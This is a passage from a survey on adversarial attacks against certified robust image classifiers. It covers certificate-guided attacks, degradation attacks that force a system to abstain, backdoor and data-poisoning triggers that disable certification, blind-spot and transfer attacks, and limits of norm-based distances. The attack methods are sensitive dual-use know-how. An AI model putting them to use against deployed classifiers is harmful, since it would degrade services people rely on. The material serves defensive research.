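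The original image's certificate allows only the attack's first jump. Every later step requires a new certificate for an input the attacker chooses, so a service would have to certify a long run of slightly different images for the same user. An operator could limit such requests. Computing time would also limit them if the service certified as thoroughly as Cohen and colleagues, who needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet image.

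### Withholding certificates

Cullen and colleagues argue that the only appropriate defence is to keep certificates confidential. They recommend releasing only the predicted class, because an attacker who knows the class probabilities and σ can calculate the radius from the smoothing formula even if the radius itself is hidden.

Withholding certificates removes much of their value to the user. Someone who receives only a label can't tell a prediction with a radius of 1.2 from one with a radius of 0.01, so they can't choose to have a person check the weaker one. They also have to trust the operator that a certificate exists. The operator can still use the radii internally to flag doubtful inputs, and can publish the certified accuracy on a test set, which doesn't reveal where the boundary lies around a particular image. This remedy isn't available for a model with public weights.

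Cullen and colleagues admit that a determined attacker could still build a substitute model and attack that. They expect attacks to take more effort if this information is withheld, but leave testing how well this works to future research.

In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) ran three existing attacks that use only labels against smoothed ResNet-50 networks, on 200 ImageNet images with up to 2,000 queries each. The attacks succeeded, but their average perturbations were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. The Certification Aware Attack's median perturbations on ImageNet were about 2.3 and 2.6 times the radius. The two sets of results come from different networks, noise levels and numbers of noisy copies, so they don't measure the benefit of withholding certificates, but they are consistent with the claim that an attacker who sees only labels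 has a harder task.

Maho and colleagues also found that the best settings for a certificate are poor for resisting such attackers. A large certified radius requires many noisy copies and a large σ. In their tests, the classifier resisted all three attacks better with fewer copies, because labels near the boundary then became random and misled the attackers during their binary searches. Raising σ from 0.05 to 0.15 increased the accuracy loss from 3% to 12% and added little resistance. An operator who keeps the certificates private could therefore choose a more accurate classifier that needs less computation, but would have weaker certificates for internal use.

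### Measuring how tight a certificate is

A defender can use the same attack to check the certificates. The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, and any successful attack gives an upper bound. If a CIFAR-10 image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attack finds a perturbation 56% larger, which is the median excess, the boundary is between 0.5 and 0.78 away.

Cullen and colleagues found a wider gap on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and wider gaps for images on which the winning class had a smaller share of the vote. They suggest that certificates have the most room for improvement on these images. The gap alone can't prove this, because either a weak attack or a loose certificate can produce a wide gap.

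Part of the gap comes from the certificate, because the smoothing formula assumes the worst case, a flat boundary. In the earlier example of a class that occupies the interval from −1 to 1, the smoothed edge lies 18% beyond the certified radius at σ = 0.5 and 96% beyond it at σ = 1.0. The vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius, so any improvement needs more information about the network. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a radius that also uses a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change. Sampling widens the gap in two ways. The defender has to calculate the radius from a cautious estimate of the vote share, and an attacker who wants the wrong label reliably has to go some way past the boundary, where the vote is no longer close to a tie, as Maho and colleagues point out.

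On very small networks, one can close the gap almost entirely. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) combined the Carlini–Wagner attack with Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or produces one. Starting from the attack's result, they used binary search until the upper and lower bounds on the smallest perturbation differed by less than 0.001. Their MNIST network had 72 hidden units and 97% accuracy. Under the l-infinity norm, Reluplex finished 38 of 90 cases, in which the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, because the attack had settled into a local minimum.

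Carlini and colleagues then used the method to test adversarial training. On 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both versions of the network, adversarial training raised the average minimum perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. For those cases, the defence had moved the boundary away from the images rather than just making adversarial examples harder for the attack to find. Exact verification could not handle networks with more than a few hundred units at the time, so they could not check whether the result holds for larger ones.

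## Making a certified classifier withhold its answers

If a system refuses to answer without a certificate, an attacker may be satisfied with preventing it from answering. "Certified defence" often refers only to how a network is trained, or to its certified accuracy on a test set. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, distinguish both from a third meaning, in which the system tries to certify each input as it arrives and abstains if the check fails.

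Suppose the attacker can change an image by at most ε, and the system answers only if the certified radius at the image it receives is at least ε. The original image is then inside the certified ball, so the attacker can't have changed the prediction. Liu, Miné and colleagues proposed this check in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Local Robustness Verification* (2020). For Lipschitz networks, it adds almost no computation. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reduces detecting adversarial inputs to the same kind of test.

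### Pushing an input towards the boundary

Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* that an attacker can make the check fail without exceeding the limit ε. For example, an image 1.5ε from the decision boundary passes an exact check. If the attacker moves it ε straight towards the boundary, it ends up 0.5ε away. The prediction is still correct, but the ball of radius ε around the altered image now crosses the boundary, so the system rejects it.

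The four-pixel classifier provides a numerical example of this. Its image has a certified radius of 0.05, so it passes a check that requires at least 0.03. Changing every pixel by 0.03 in the worst direction lowers the total from 0.2 to 0.08 and the radius to 0.02. The image is still classified as A, but the system withholds that answer because the radius is now too small to pass the check.

An attacker must move an image at distance m from the boundary by m to change its label, but by only slightly more than m − ε to make the classifier reject it. The image is therefore safe from every attack of size ε only if it is at least 2ε from the boundary.

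Leino and colleagues demonstrated the attack on state-of-the-art certified defences. They call any such check inherently over-cautious, because it rejects inputs that get the same label as every valid input within ε. In the example, the part of the ball beyond the boundary may contain no real image that the attacker could have started from. But the check can't distinguish real images from other points, so it treats all of them as possible originals.

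More precise certification doesn't solve this. *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness* (2022) recommends combining fast approximate checks with an exact one to eliminate unnecessary rejections caused by loose bounds. But the image at 0.5ε isn't robust at ε, so an exact check rejects it too. Loose bounds increase the margin an image needs. In the earlier one-pixel network, before its weights adapted, an image had to be more than 3ε from the boundary to pass interval bound propagation, so it would have to be more than 4ε away to resist a degradation attack.

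The operator could lower the threshold to ε/2. If the check is exact, an image with a margin of 1.5ε will then still pass after an attack of size ε. However, an attacker could take an image 0.4ε from the boundary, which the system would have rejected, and move it 0.6ε into the wrong region, where the system accepts the wrong label. An image that passed the ε/2 check before the attack can't end up more than ε/2 inside the wrong region. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, formalise robustness for a classifier together with its run-time check, and train networks for that combined behaviour.

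Tobler and colleagues found a second bug that made the Lipschitz certifier they examined accept inputs it should have rejected. The program certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at any ε, even though such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. Someone with access to the weights could find such an input by gradient descent.

### What a margin of 2ε costs

An obvious defence is to train the network for certificates at 2ε and check them at ε. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) report baseline figures that give an idea of the trade-off in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*. They trained small networks on MNIST and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs in 43 classes, and certified them under the l-infinity norm with auto_LiRPA, a program that uses convex relaxations. The table shows the share of unaltered test images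 certified at a given limit and at twice that limit.

| Training | MNIST, 0.02 | MNIST, 0.04 | GTSRB, 0.005 | GTSRB, 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 18.9% | 46.7% | 18.7% |
| Adversarial | 92.1% | 34.4% | 62.5% | 40.1% |
| Certified (CROWN-IBP) | 97.3% | 95.7% | 83.2% | 73.4% |

With a check at 0.02, the ordinary MNIST network would answer on 87.5% of clean digits, but only about 19% have a proven margin of twice that size. Some of the other digits may still resist a degradation attack, because a certificate gives only a lower bound on the margin. For networks with certified training, doubling the limit lowers the certified share by 1.6 percentage points on MNIST and about 10 on traffic signs. These shares include robust predictions that are wrong. The MNIST figures for different limits come from separately trained networks.

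On harder images, the larger margin also reduces clean accuracy. In De Bartolomeis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, doubling the limit from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered it by nine percentage points. Since certified balls with different labels can't overlap, two images with different labels can both resist degradation only if they are at least 4ε apart, wherever the boundary is placed.

The degradation attack works because the system uses the certificate to decide whether to answer, so the attack doesn't depend on a moved boundary. Certified training, which pushes the boundary away from the training images, makes the attack harder.

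Some boundaries don't need a margin. Leino and Fredrikson note in *Relaxing Local Robustness* that when a photograph shows two subjects, the choice between their labels may be arbitrary. They define weaker robustness properties that don't require strict separation in such cases, so a system can reject fewer inputs.

### A trigger that removes the certificate

A margin of 2ε does not protect against an attacker who has influenced the training. Lorenz and colleagues studied this case in the main part of their 2023 paper, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker activates by adding a particular mark, the trigger, to an input. Their backdoor makes certification fail, whereas most backdoors produce a wrong label. The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the top left corner, a much larger change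 than the certificates' limits of 0.005 to 0.05.

In the direct attack, a malicious supplier trains the network and sells it to the victim. The training loss rewards correct labels and strong certificates on clean images. For images with the trigger, another loss term raises the highest possible score of at least one wrong class until it reaches the lowest possible score of the right class, and the certificate fails. The term is then zero, so it doesn't keep distorting the network.

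In the indirect attack, the victim trains the network but uses some data from the attacker. The attacker adds images amounting to 1% of the training set, each with the trigger and a random label. Because the labels are random, the network can't learn a stable answer for triggered images. Its class scores for those images end up close together, so the certifier can't prove that any class leads.

The table gives the share of predictions certified after the indirect attack, on clean test images and then on the same images with the trigger.

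| Victim's training method | MNIST, 0.02 | GTSRB, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% / 15.6% | 38.4% / 13.1% |
| Adversarial | 91.5% / 15.7% | 56.4% / 17.5% |
| Certified (CROWN-IBP) | 97.2% / 33.8% | 82.2% / 40.8% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. The white square had almost no effect on networks without the backdoor. DeepPoly, another certifier, gave nearly the same results on the MNIST networks. The backdoor was less well hidden on traffic signs, where the share of clean images certified fell from 46.7% for the ordinary network to 38.4% for the backdoored one. But a victim would need an unpoisoned network to compare against to notice the drop.

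According to the paper's abstract, poisoning 1% of the data can reduce certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points, but that figure comes from a direct attack with an extra loss term that rewards correct labels on triggered images. At a limit of 0.05, the resulting network certified 94.1% of clean digits and none of the triggered ones, although it labelled 98.6% of the triggered ones correctly. The largest drop from poisoning in the main MNIST experiment was 77 points. In a separate test with ordinary training, the certified share fell by about 85 points, from 88.3% to 3.5%, and half as much poison still reduced it to 8.9%.

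Poisoning had a different effect on MNIST networks with certified training at large limits. At 0.05, the network still certified 93.6% of triggered digits. But accuracy on triggered digits averaged only 8.8% over the five limits tested, so it was at most 44% at 0.05, and at least about half of the triggered digits there were certified with a wrong label. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that certified training rewards a large lead so strongly that the network assigns an arbitrary label and makes it robust.

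This is worse for the operator than an abstention, because the check passes and nobody looks at the image. It also contradicts Lorenz and colleagues' own statement that a run-time certificate can guarantee that nobody has manipulated the input. The proof covers only changes within ε, as with a spoofed certificate. *Position* (2025) warns that users who overlook such distinctions may get "more security theater than actual security".

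The evidence for larger networks is weaker. On traffic signs, a network with six convolutional layers certified 20% of clean images and 10% of triggered ones at a limit of 0.005. At 0.01, it certified no images of either kind. A system that checked certificates at these limits would already reject most clean images, so an attacker would have little to gain.

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing backdoor defences. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean data, worked best. On the ordinary MNIST network, removing 75% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer raised the certified share of triggered digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for clean digits. Neural Cleanse and Trojan Network Detection did not detect the backdoor, because it doesn't favour any one class. None of the three defences examines the training data, where a simple search for repeated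 patterns might find the white square.

*How Robust Are Randomized Smoothing Based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* describes a poisoning attack that lowers a smoothed classifier's average certified radius for a chosen class. The poisoned images have correct labels and distortions that people can't easily see. The attack worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even when the victim trained on noisy images or used MACER. Because the attack needs no trigger, a defender could look for the damage by measuring each class's certified radii on clean test images.

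### When a rejection does harm

A rejection does little harm if it is rare and someone can handle the input another way. An archive that sorts old photographs can leave a few for a person to label later. Lorenz and colleagues express the effect on a system's average usefulness as

u_total = (1 − a) u_model + a u_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs on which the model abstains. The average cost is c_total = c_model + a c_fallback, since the system always runs the model first. They estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a network to classify an input, so even a small rise in a can overload the staff.

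One of their examples is an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertified cases to human reviewers. Suppose it receives 10,000 submissions a day and its abstention rates match those of the poisoned MNIST network with certified training, 2.8% without the trigger and 66.2% with it. Reviewers would normally see 280 cases a day. If an attacker gets the trigger into 1,000 of the submissions, perhaps through a widely used code library, reviewers would see about 914. The extra cases can delay everyone else's updates even if no malware gets past the scanner.

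The other example is a self-driving car that hands control to the driver when it can't certify its reading of a traffic sign. A sticker on a sign could then disable the self-driving function in every affected car that passes. Both examples are hypothetical, and Mangal and colleagues note that certified defences aren't widely used.

Whether an attacker benefits from a single rejection depends on what the system does next. AIhub's *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature convex neural networks* (2023) points out that a spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate mail, never the reverse. If the filter delivers messages it can't certify, forcing a rejection is as good for the spammer as fooling the classifier. If it quarantines them, the spammer gains nothing, but users may lose legitimate messages. The operator can reduce this loss by requiring certificates only for the verdict "legitimate",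 because the spammer has no reason to get a message classified as spam.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. They also call for guarantees on how often an attacker can force an abstention. Certification at 2ε can provide such a guarantee against degradation attacks. If interval or Lipschitz bounds certify 95% of test images at 2ε, an attacker limited to ε can force rejections on at most the other 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover images with a planted trigger, and it applies to new inputs only if they resemble the test images.

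Using a second certified network as the fallback creates another risk. Suppose the first network certifies an image as an A. An attacker changes the image by less than ε, so the first network still predicts A but can no longer certify it. The system then passes the altered image to the second network, which may certify it as a B. Both certificates are correct, but the attacker has changed the system's answer within the certified radius. A certificate for the combined system therefore has to cover the switch from one network to the other. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examines ensembles of certified networks.

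## Attacks helped by gaps and flatness in robust boundaries

Robust training controls the decision boundary only in the perturbation balls around the training images. Elsewhere, its position and shape are side effects of training. An attacker can start from images slightly unlike the training data, exploit the flatness of a robust boundary, or use a robust network to prepare attacks on other networks. Only the first has worked in published tests on networks with certified training. The evidence for the other two comes from networks with adversarial training.

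### Grey digits and the blind-spot attack

In a separate paper from the one on CROWN-IBP, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, looked for images that people and the network both read correctly but around which the network is not robust. They call these images blind spots. To make them, they only adjusted the contrast and brightness of test images. With pixel values from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white), they replaced each value x with

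x′ = αx + β,

where α is slightly below 1 and β is zero or a small positive number. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, white strokes stay white and the black background becomes a very dark grey. They then used the Carlini–Wagner attack to search for a small perturbation of the transformed image.

Lower contrast alone makes an image somewhat easier to attack. Multiplying every pixel of the four-pixel image by 0.9 lowers the classifier's total from 0.2 to 0.18 and the certified radius from 0.05 to 0.045. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted successes under a stricter limit of αε instead of ε. Under that limit, the scaling would not make the four-pixel classifier any easier to fool.

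The table gives their results for α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 under the stricter limit. Each cell shows the figure for the original test images, then the one for the transformed images. The attack success rates cover only images that the network classified correctly.

| Training method and limit | Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, l-infinity 0.3 | MNIST | 98.2% / 98.5% | 9.7% / 82.5% |
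| Adversarial, l-infinity 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST | 86.1% / 86.2% | 6.4% / 56.0% |
| Certified (Wong and Kolter), l-infinity 0.1 | MNIST | 97.5% / 97.4% | 2.2% / 80.7% |
| Certified (Wong and Kolter), l-infinity 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST | 79.1% / 79.2% | 6.9% / 65.2% |
| Sinha and colleagues, l2 2.0 | MNIST | 98.7% / 98.4% | 12.2% / 45.6% |
| Sinha and colleagues, l2 2.0 | Fashion-MNIST | 88.5% / 87.8% | 31.4% / 62.9% |

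Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing. Sinha and colleagues' method is a form of adversarial training with its own certificate. In every row, the transformation hardly affected accuracy but made the network much easier to attack. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, the attack on the adversarially trained MNIST network succeeded on 99.95% of images.

### Distance from the training data

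Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to distance from the training data. To measure it, they passed images through a network, recorded the values in one of its last layers, and averaged the l2 distance from a test image's values to those of its five nearest training images. On unaltered test images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset, attacks on robust networks succeeded more often the further the image was from the training set. The trend held whether the distances came from an ordinary or an adversarially trained network, and on CIFAR-10 it also held with 1,000 neighbours instead of five. They report a similar correlation for certified defences.

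Distance to the training set, which predicted failure on the unaltered images, does not explain failure on the transformed ones. When Zhang and colleagues transformed MNIST images with α = 0.7 and β = 0, the distances barely changed, but attack success under the stricter limit rose from 9.7% to 82.5%. They conclude that a defender could not detect such images by their distance.

Their figures suggest a simpler explanation. The transformation with α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 changes the background pixels by 0.1 and leaves the white ones unchanged, so the transformed digit lies on the edge of the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around the original. A certificate at that radius would still cover the transformed digit, but adding the attacker's perturbation can move it outside the ball.

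The furthest any pixel can end up from its original value is the largest pixel change in the transformation plus the limit on the attack. On the certified MNIST network, the attack's success rate rises with this sum.

| α, β | Largest change from the transformation | Limit on the attack | Sum | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (original) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 2.2% |
| 0.95, 0 | 0.025 | 0.095 | 0.120 | 4.4% |
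| 0.9, 0 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.140 | 15.4% |
| 0.95, 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.145 | 17.6% |
| 0.9, 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.190 | 80.7% |

The adversarially trained MNIST network follows the same pattern across all 13 combinations of transformation and limit in the paper. Attack success is 10% at a sum of 0.30, 52% at 0.34, 82.5% at 0.37 and about 94% at 0.40. Tramèr and colleagues' network trained at 0.3 did about as badly under a PGD attack at 0.4 without any transformation. Training seems to have pushed the boundary just past ε, and the transformation uses up part of that distance. Attacking the original digits at the larger limits would test this explanation directly, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing this.

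The attack matters even if this explanation is right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it goes beyond the threat model of adversarial training, but a user who submits a slightly grey digit has no reason to expect less protection. Certifying each image as it arrives would not help that user much. On the certified MNIST network, 86% of correctly classified grey digits had an adversarial example within 0.1, so no sound certifier could certify them at that radius, and the system would have to reject them even without an attack.

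Training on images with varied contrast might remove this particular weakness, but Zhang and colleagues argue that no practical amount of data could cover every harmless variation of a complex photograph. They also argue that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images are already in blind spots.

Later certified networks also have trouble with brightness. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, tested MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption that leave the digit readable. Certified training gave higher accuracy than ordinary training on many of them, but both certified and adversarial training failed on the brightness corruption. The test measured accuracy without an attack, so it doesn't show how small a perturbation would fool the newer networks on slightly greyer digits.

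### Flat boundaries and attackers who see only labels

An attacker who sees only the predicted label has no gradient to follow, so they have to find the boundary's direction by trial. A typical attack starts from an image with a different label and moves it towards the original until the prediction changes, which gives a point on the boundary. The attacker then makes many small random changes to that point and averages the ones that lead to the wrong label. This average approximates the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary, and the attacker uses it to choose which way to move the original image.

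This works best on a flat boundary. The four-pixel classifier's boundary is flat, so its normal is the same at every point, and an estimate of it made at one point is valid everywhere. On a curved boundary, an estimate made at one point can be wrong elsewhere. *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) cites earlier evidence that adversarial training flattens the boundary, and argues that this helps attackers who see only labels.

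They define the robustness gain of adversarial training against a given attack as

η = (l2 size of the perturbation needed on the robust network) / (l2 size needed on the ordinary network).

One study compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. DeepFool, a white-box attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that works, needed an l2 size of 0.209 on the ordinary network and 3.618 on the robust one. The ratio of the two, called the gain, was about 17; a gain of 1 would mean that adversarial training had made no difference. The gain was lower for the three attacks that saw only labels, which were run on 300 images, and it rose as the attacker was allowed more queries.

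A lower gain does not by itself show that flatness helped the attack. Suppose an attacker with few queries always ends up with a perturbation 2 units larger than the smallest possible. The sizes would be about 2.2 on the ordinary network and 5.6 on the robust one, a gain of only 2.5, even though the shape of the boundary had no effect.

A comparison between two of the label-only attacks, GeoDA and HopSkipJump, is more convincing. GeoDA explicitly relies on the boundary being nearly flat. On the ordinary network, the two attacks found perturbations of almost the same size. On the robust network, GeoDA's were much smaller for the same number of queries, as expected if flatness helps. The result comes from one pair of networks, and Rahmati and colleagues also helped to develop GeoDA. Adversarial training still helped against all three attacks tested, since each needed larger perturbations on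 the robust network for a fixed number of queries.

White-box attackers benefit too, though only by saving time. DeepFool treats the network as linear, moves the input to where the boundary would then be, and repeats this step until the prediction changes. It needed a median of four steps on the ordinary network and two on the robust one, and the maximum fell from 15 to four.

Rahmati and colleagues did not test certified networks. *CTBENCH* provides the closest evidence for these by measuring the share of unstable neurons, the ReLU units that switch on or off within the perturbation ball. Each switch usually bends the function that the network computes, so fewer switches make it closer to linear. On MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.1, the share in an IBP-trained network was about a third of that in a network trained with EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training. *CTBENCH* concludes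 that certified training makes the search for adversarial examples easier.

Its CIFAR-10 results are consistent with that conclusion. At a limit of 8/255, the IBP network kept 35.48% accuracy under attack, and certificates covered 35.28% of test images, so the attack can have missed adversarial examples on at most 0.2% of test images. For the network trained with PGD, the certifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so the gap between its 35.93% accuracy under attack and its true robust accuracy is unknown.

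These were white-box attacks, and smoothness inside the ball isn't quite the same as a flat boundary. Label-only attackers would plausibly also do better against networks with certified training, but *CTBENCH* includes no such test. Maho and colleagues ran label-only attacks on smoothed classifiers, but their experiments don't separate the effect of flatness from that of the random labels near the boundary.

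### Using a robust network against other networks

An attacker who can't query the target can prepare adversarial examples on a surrogate, a different network whose weights are available. These examples can also fool the target because the boundaries of separately trained networks often lie close together, as the 2017 displacement measurements showed. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested whether adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate.

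They collected 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Since testing all pairs would have taken too long, they chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, again in both versions. On each surrogate, they altered 2,000 ImageNet images with the Momentum Integrated Gradient attack, at an l-infinity limit of 16/255. The table shows the average accuracy of the targets, so a low figure means the attack transferred well. The first row gives the average for the same targets on unaltered images.

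| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy by about 51 points on both ordinary and robust targets. The ordinary surrogates lowered it by 45 points on ordinary targets but only 16 on robust ones, so a robust surrogate has a larger advantage when the target is also robust.

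Ordinary surrogates sometimes worked better against closely related ordinary networks. Attacks crafted on an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for attacks crafted on an adversarially trained DenseNet121. An attacker who knows the target's architecture may therefore prefer an ordinary surrogate.

Awad and colleagues think that attacks made on robust networks transfer better because these networks rely on features that many networks share. In a photograph of an ostrich, the pixels that mattered most to the robust DenseNet121 were on the head, body and legs, while those that mattered most to the ordinary version were spread over feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape could mislead many networks, but this explanation rests on a few examples.

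The main weakness of the experiment is the size of the perturbations. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks at a limit of 2/255 but attacked them at 16/255. Even at 5/255, a direct PGD attack left all of these networks with less than 13% accuracy, so they had little robustness left at 16/255. Perturbations that large can also damage an image enough to confuse networks that share no particular weakness.

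In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for robust surrogates at 16/255. PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time on average, while examples made on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time.

At 4/255, the rates were far lower. PGD examples made on one adversarially trained network fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, although direct attacks on the same networks succeeded on 14–42% of images. Examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks 2.8% of the time. Examples made on the robust ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary version 5.6% of the time, while those made on the ordinary version fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time. Robust networks still make better surrogates at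 small perturbation limits, but most of their adversarial examples don't transfer.

Wang and colleagues found much more transfer among purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. At 4/255, examples prepared against one diffusion-based purifier succeeded against eight others on 58–96% of images. Transfer was probably easier because all the purifiers fed the same ResNet-50, whose weights the attacker knew. Wang and colleagues did not test DensePure, the certified defence that also uses a diffusion model.

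Neither transfer study included certified networks. A certificate covers transferred perturbations like any others. A certified network might make a particularly good surrogate for attacking other networks, but this has not been tested.

*CTBENCH* found 452 of 10,000 MNIST test digits on which none of the six certified networks could be certified at a perturbation limit of 0.3. If the networks failed independently, we would expect almost none. The overlap may point to shared weaknesses, but the networks may also fail on the same digits because those digits are hard to read. A shared failure to certify also doesn't mean that one perturbation would fool all six.

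### Transforming the perturbation

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, claim that a simple attack can defeat networks that withstand AutoAttack. They compute a perturbation with the one-step fast gradient sign method and transform it slightly before adding it to the image.

The importance of this result depends on the size of the transformed perturbation. Shifting a perturbation sideways by a few pixels doesn't enlarge any of its values, so it stays within the same l-infinity limit. If that were enough to fool the networks, AutoAttack would have missed adversarial examples that a one-step method can find, and the published robustness scores would be too high. A transformation that enlarges some values could take the perturbation outside the limit, and AutoAttack's scores don't measure robustness to such perturbations.

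The abstract gives no perturbation sizes or success rates and doesn't mention certified networks. Its conclusion that defences may generalise poorly "beyond their assumed threat models" fits the second case better. The claim is therefore weak evidence against AutoAttack scores.

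## What the attacks show about the limits of classifiers

Most of the attacks described earlier make a certified classifier fail while its certificates remain correct. The cause could be the distance used to define a small change, the training data, the certification method, or classifiers themselves. A better distance or more data could in principle fix the failures, but a limit on classifiers would apply to every future design.

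### The distance measure

Invariance attacks work because the distance between two images under a norm doesn't always match how similar they look to people. A defender might replace the norm with an aligned distance, which puts an image closer to all members of its own class than to any other image. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as the classification task.

Someone who has an aligned distance for handwritten digits can build a perfect classifier by storing one labelled image of each digit and giving each new image the label of the closest stored one. If the new image is a 3, the stored 3 must be closer than the other nine images, so the label is right. Conversely, anyone who has a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they don't.

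The lemma only rules out the shortcut of finding a perfectly aligned distance first and then deriving the classifier from it with little extra work. It doesn't prove that robust classification is impossible. People can label digits, so an aligned distance exists, namely one that is 0 when they give two images the same label and 1 otherwise. The lemma also doesn't cover approximately aligned distances, which might still support useful certificates. Even a perfectly aligned distance might be of little use to a certifier. Under the 0-or-1 distance, a ball of radius 0.5 around a 3 contains every possible 3, so certifying that ball would mean proving that the classifier gives all of them the same label.

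For photographs, the norm of a change can be a poor measure of how much it alters what people see, even at sizes close to those used in practice. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which an l-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size doesn't change what people see in the image.

Bartoldson and colleagues argue that this misalignment limits the scores that networks can achieve on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They fitted scaling laws to a series of adversarially trained networks, to predict performance from network size and the amount and quality of training data. These formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however large the network and dataset. The researchers estimate that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some of these images no longer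 fit their original labels, in which case a classifier that always agreed with people would do no better.

The match could be a coincidence, since the prediction extrapolates a long way. The best network reached 74%, and matching people would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. In any case, misalignment doesn't explain the gap between 74% and 90%.

The harm from a misaligned distance depends on how the training objective uses it. Robust training normally requires the classifier to keep the original label throughout the perturbation ball. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) compares this with other definitions, including a true-label loss, which requires the classifier to give the correct label at every point, even where a perturbation has changed that label. An invariance example counts as an error under the true-label loss but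 as a success under the usual one. However, computing the true-label loss requires the oracle label of every point in the ball.

### What the training data leave out

The certified MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 87% on ordinary test images at a limit of 0.4, even though it ignores changes visible to people. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simple model of overly robust features, which predict the labels in a dataset and survive large perturbations but don't determine the label that people give.

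In the model, each input belongs to a class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and consists of d + 2 numbers:

- x₁ is z/2, and its sign is the true label.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise.
- The remaining d numbers are Gaussian, with mean z/√d and variance k.

A large k represents the variety of inputs in the wider world. At k = 100, x₂ agrees with the class only 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless. When people assemble a dataset, they discard unusual inputs, which lowers k to 1 + α. With α = 0.1, x₂ agrees with the class 95.5% of the time. (The model also gives a small share of inputs the wrong label, which the figures below ignore.)

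If an input has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, an attacker with an l-infinity limit of 0.99 can lower x₁ to −0.1, which changes the true label to −1. The attacker can lower x₂ only to 0.01, so a classifier that returns the sign of x₂ predicts +1 throughout the ball, even where the true label is −1.

The table compares this classifier with one that returns the sign of x₁.

| Measure | Sign of x₁ | Sign of x₂ |
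|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 100% | 95.5% |
| Keeps the correct original label, limit 0.4 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Keeps the correct original label, limit 0.99 | 0% | 95.5% |
| Gives the true label after the attack, limit 0.99 | 100% | 0% |

Robustness benchmarks use the measure in the two middle rows. It ranks the x₁ classifier higher at a limit of 0.4, but the x₂ classifier higher at 0.99. Robust training at the larger limit therefore favours the x₂ classifier, even though there is a classifier that always agrees with people.

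A classifier trained on the same data purely for accuracy fails differently. It gives some weight to each of the d weak numbers, and an attacker can change its answer by shifting each of them by an amount proportional to 1/√d.

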